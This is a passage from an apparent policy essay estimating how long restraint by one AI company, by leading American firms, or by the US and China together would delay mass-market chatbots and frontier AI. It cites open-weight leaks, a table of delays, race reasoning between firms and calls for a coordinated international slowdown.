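Open-weight releases give a better idea of the timing. Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked it within about a week. In March, a Stanford team spent less than $600 turning the smallest version of LLaMA into a passable chatbot. In July, Meta published Llama 2, including a chat version that most businesses could use free of charge. If only OpenAI had held back, the delay would probably have been four to eight months.

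If OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had all agreed to wait, another company might still have released a model as capable as GPT-3.5 about a year after ChatGPT's actual release. The French company Mistral, founded in April 2023, published a model that December which matched GPT-3.5 on most standard tests. The delay might have been longer, though, because ChatGPT's success helped to persuade investors to fund companies like Mistral.

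A law covering large public services could have slowed mass use of chatbots for as long as it lasted, even while enthusiasts and criminals kept running open models. Most people use a chatbot through a website or an app, and few would have rented a server to run a leaked model. UNU therefore goes too far in treating open models as a nearly decisive argument against any restriction.

A slower launch would also have left less money for research. Microsoft's backing and OpenAI's sales to businesses could probably have paid for models on the scale of GPT-4, but not for the data centres of 2026.

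Today, one company's restraint would delay frontier AI very little. Amodei's estimate of the gaps between companies implies that if the leader stopped completely, the second American company would usually catch up within a few months, and Chinese developers within six to twelve.

| Who holds back | Delay to mass-market chatbots, from November 2022 | Delay to the frontier, from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
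| The leading company alone | 4–8 months | A few months at most |
| The leading American companies together | About a year | 6–12 months before Chinese models catch up |
| The United States and China, with checks on both | As long as the rule lasted | Years |

These are rough estimates of the most each kind of restraint could achieve, and actual proposals would achieve less. In Lifland's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

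Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), explains why a company might refuse to stop alone. If it thinks AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well if it stays in the lead and 60 per cent if a rival leads, it will expect dropping out to make disaster more likely. The reasoning is valid, but every company can reason this way, and they cannot all be the most careful. Dearnaley also thinks Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because American ones have made it harder to train on their models' answers. If he is right, China's progress depends partly on America's, and an American slowdown would last longer than the table implies.

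Many of the people who build the models want governments to decide whether to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Fudan University describes a similar plan for a pause that would begin only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could verify that the others had stopped.

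Few governments would need to agree at first. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, UN News reports, and their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with hardly any preparation. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes the project's most ambitious plan, which would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

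The two governments are still far from such a deal. So far they have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.
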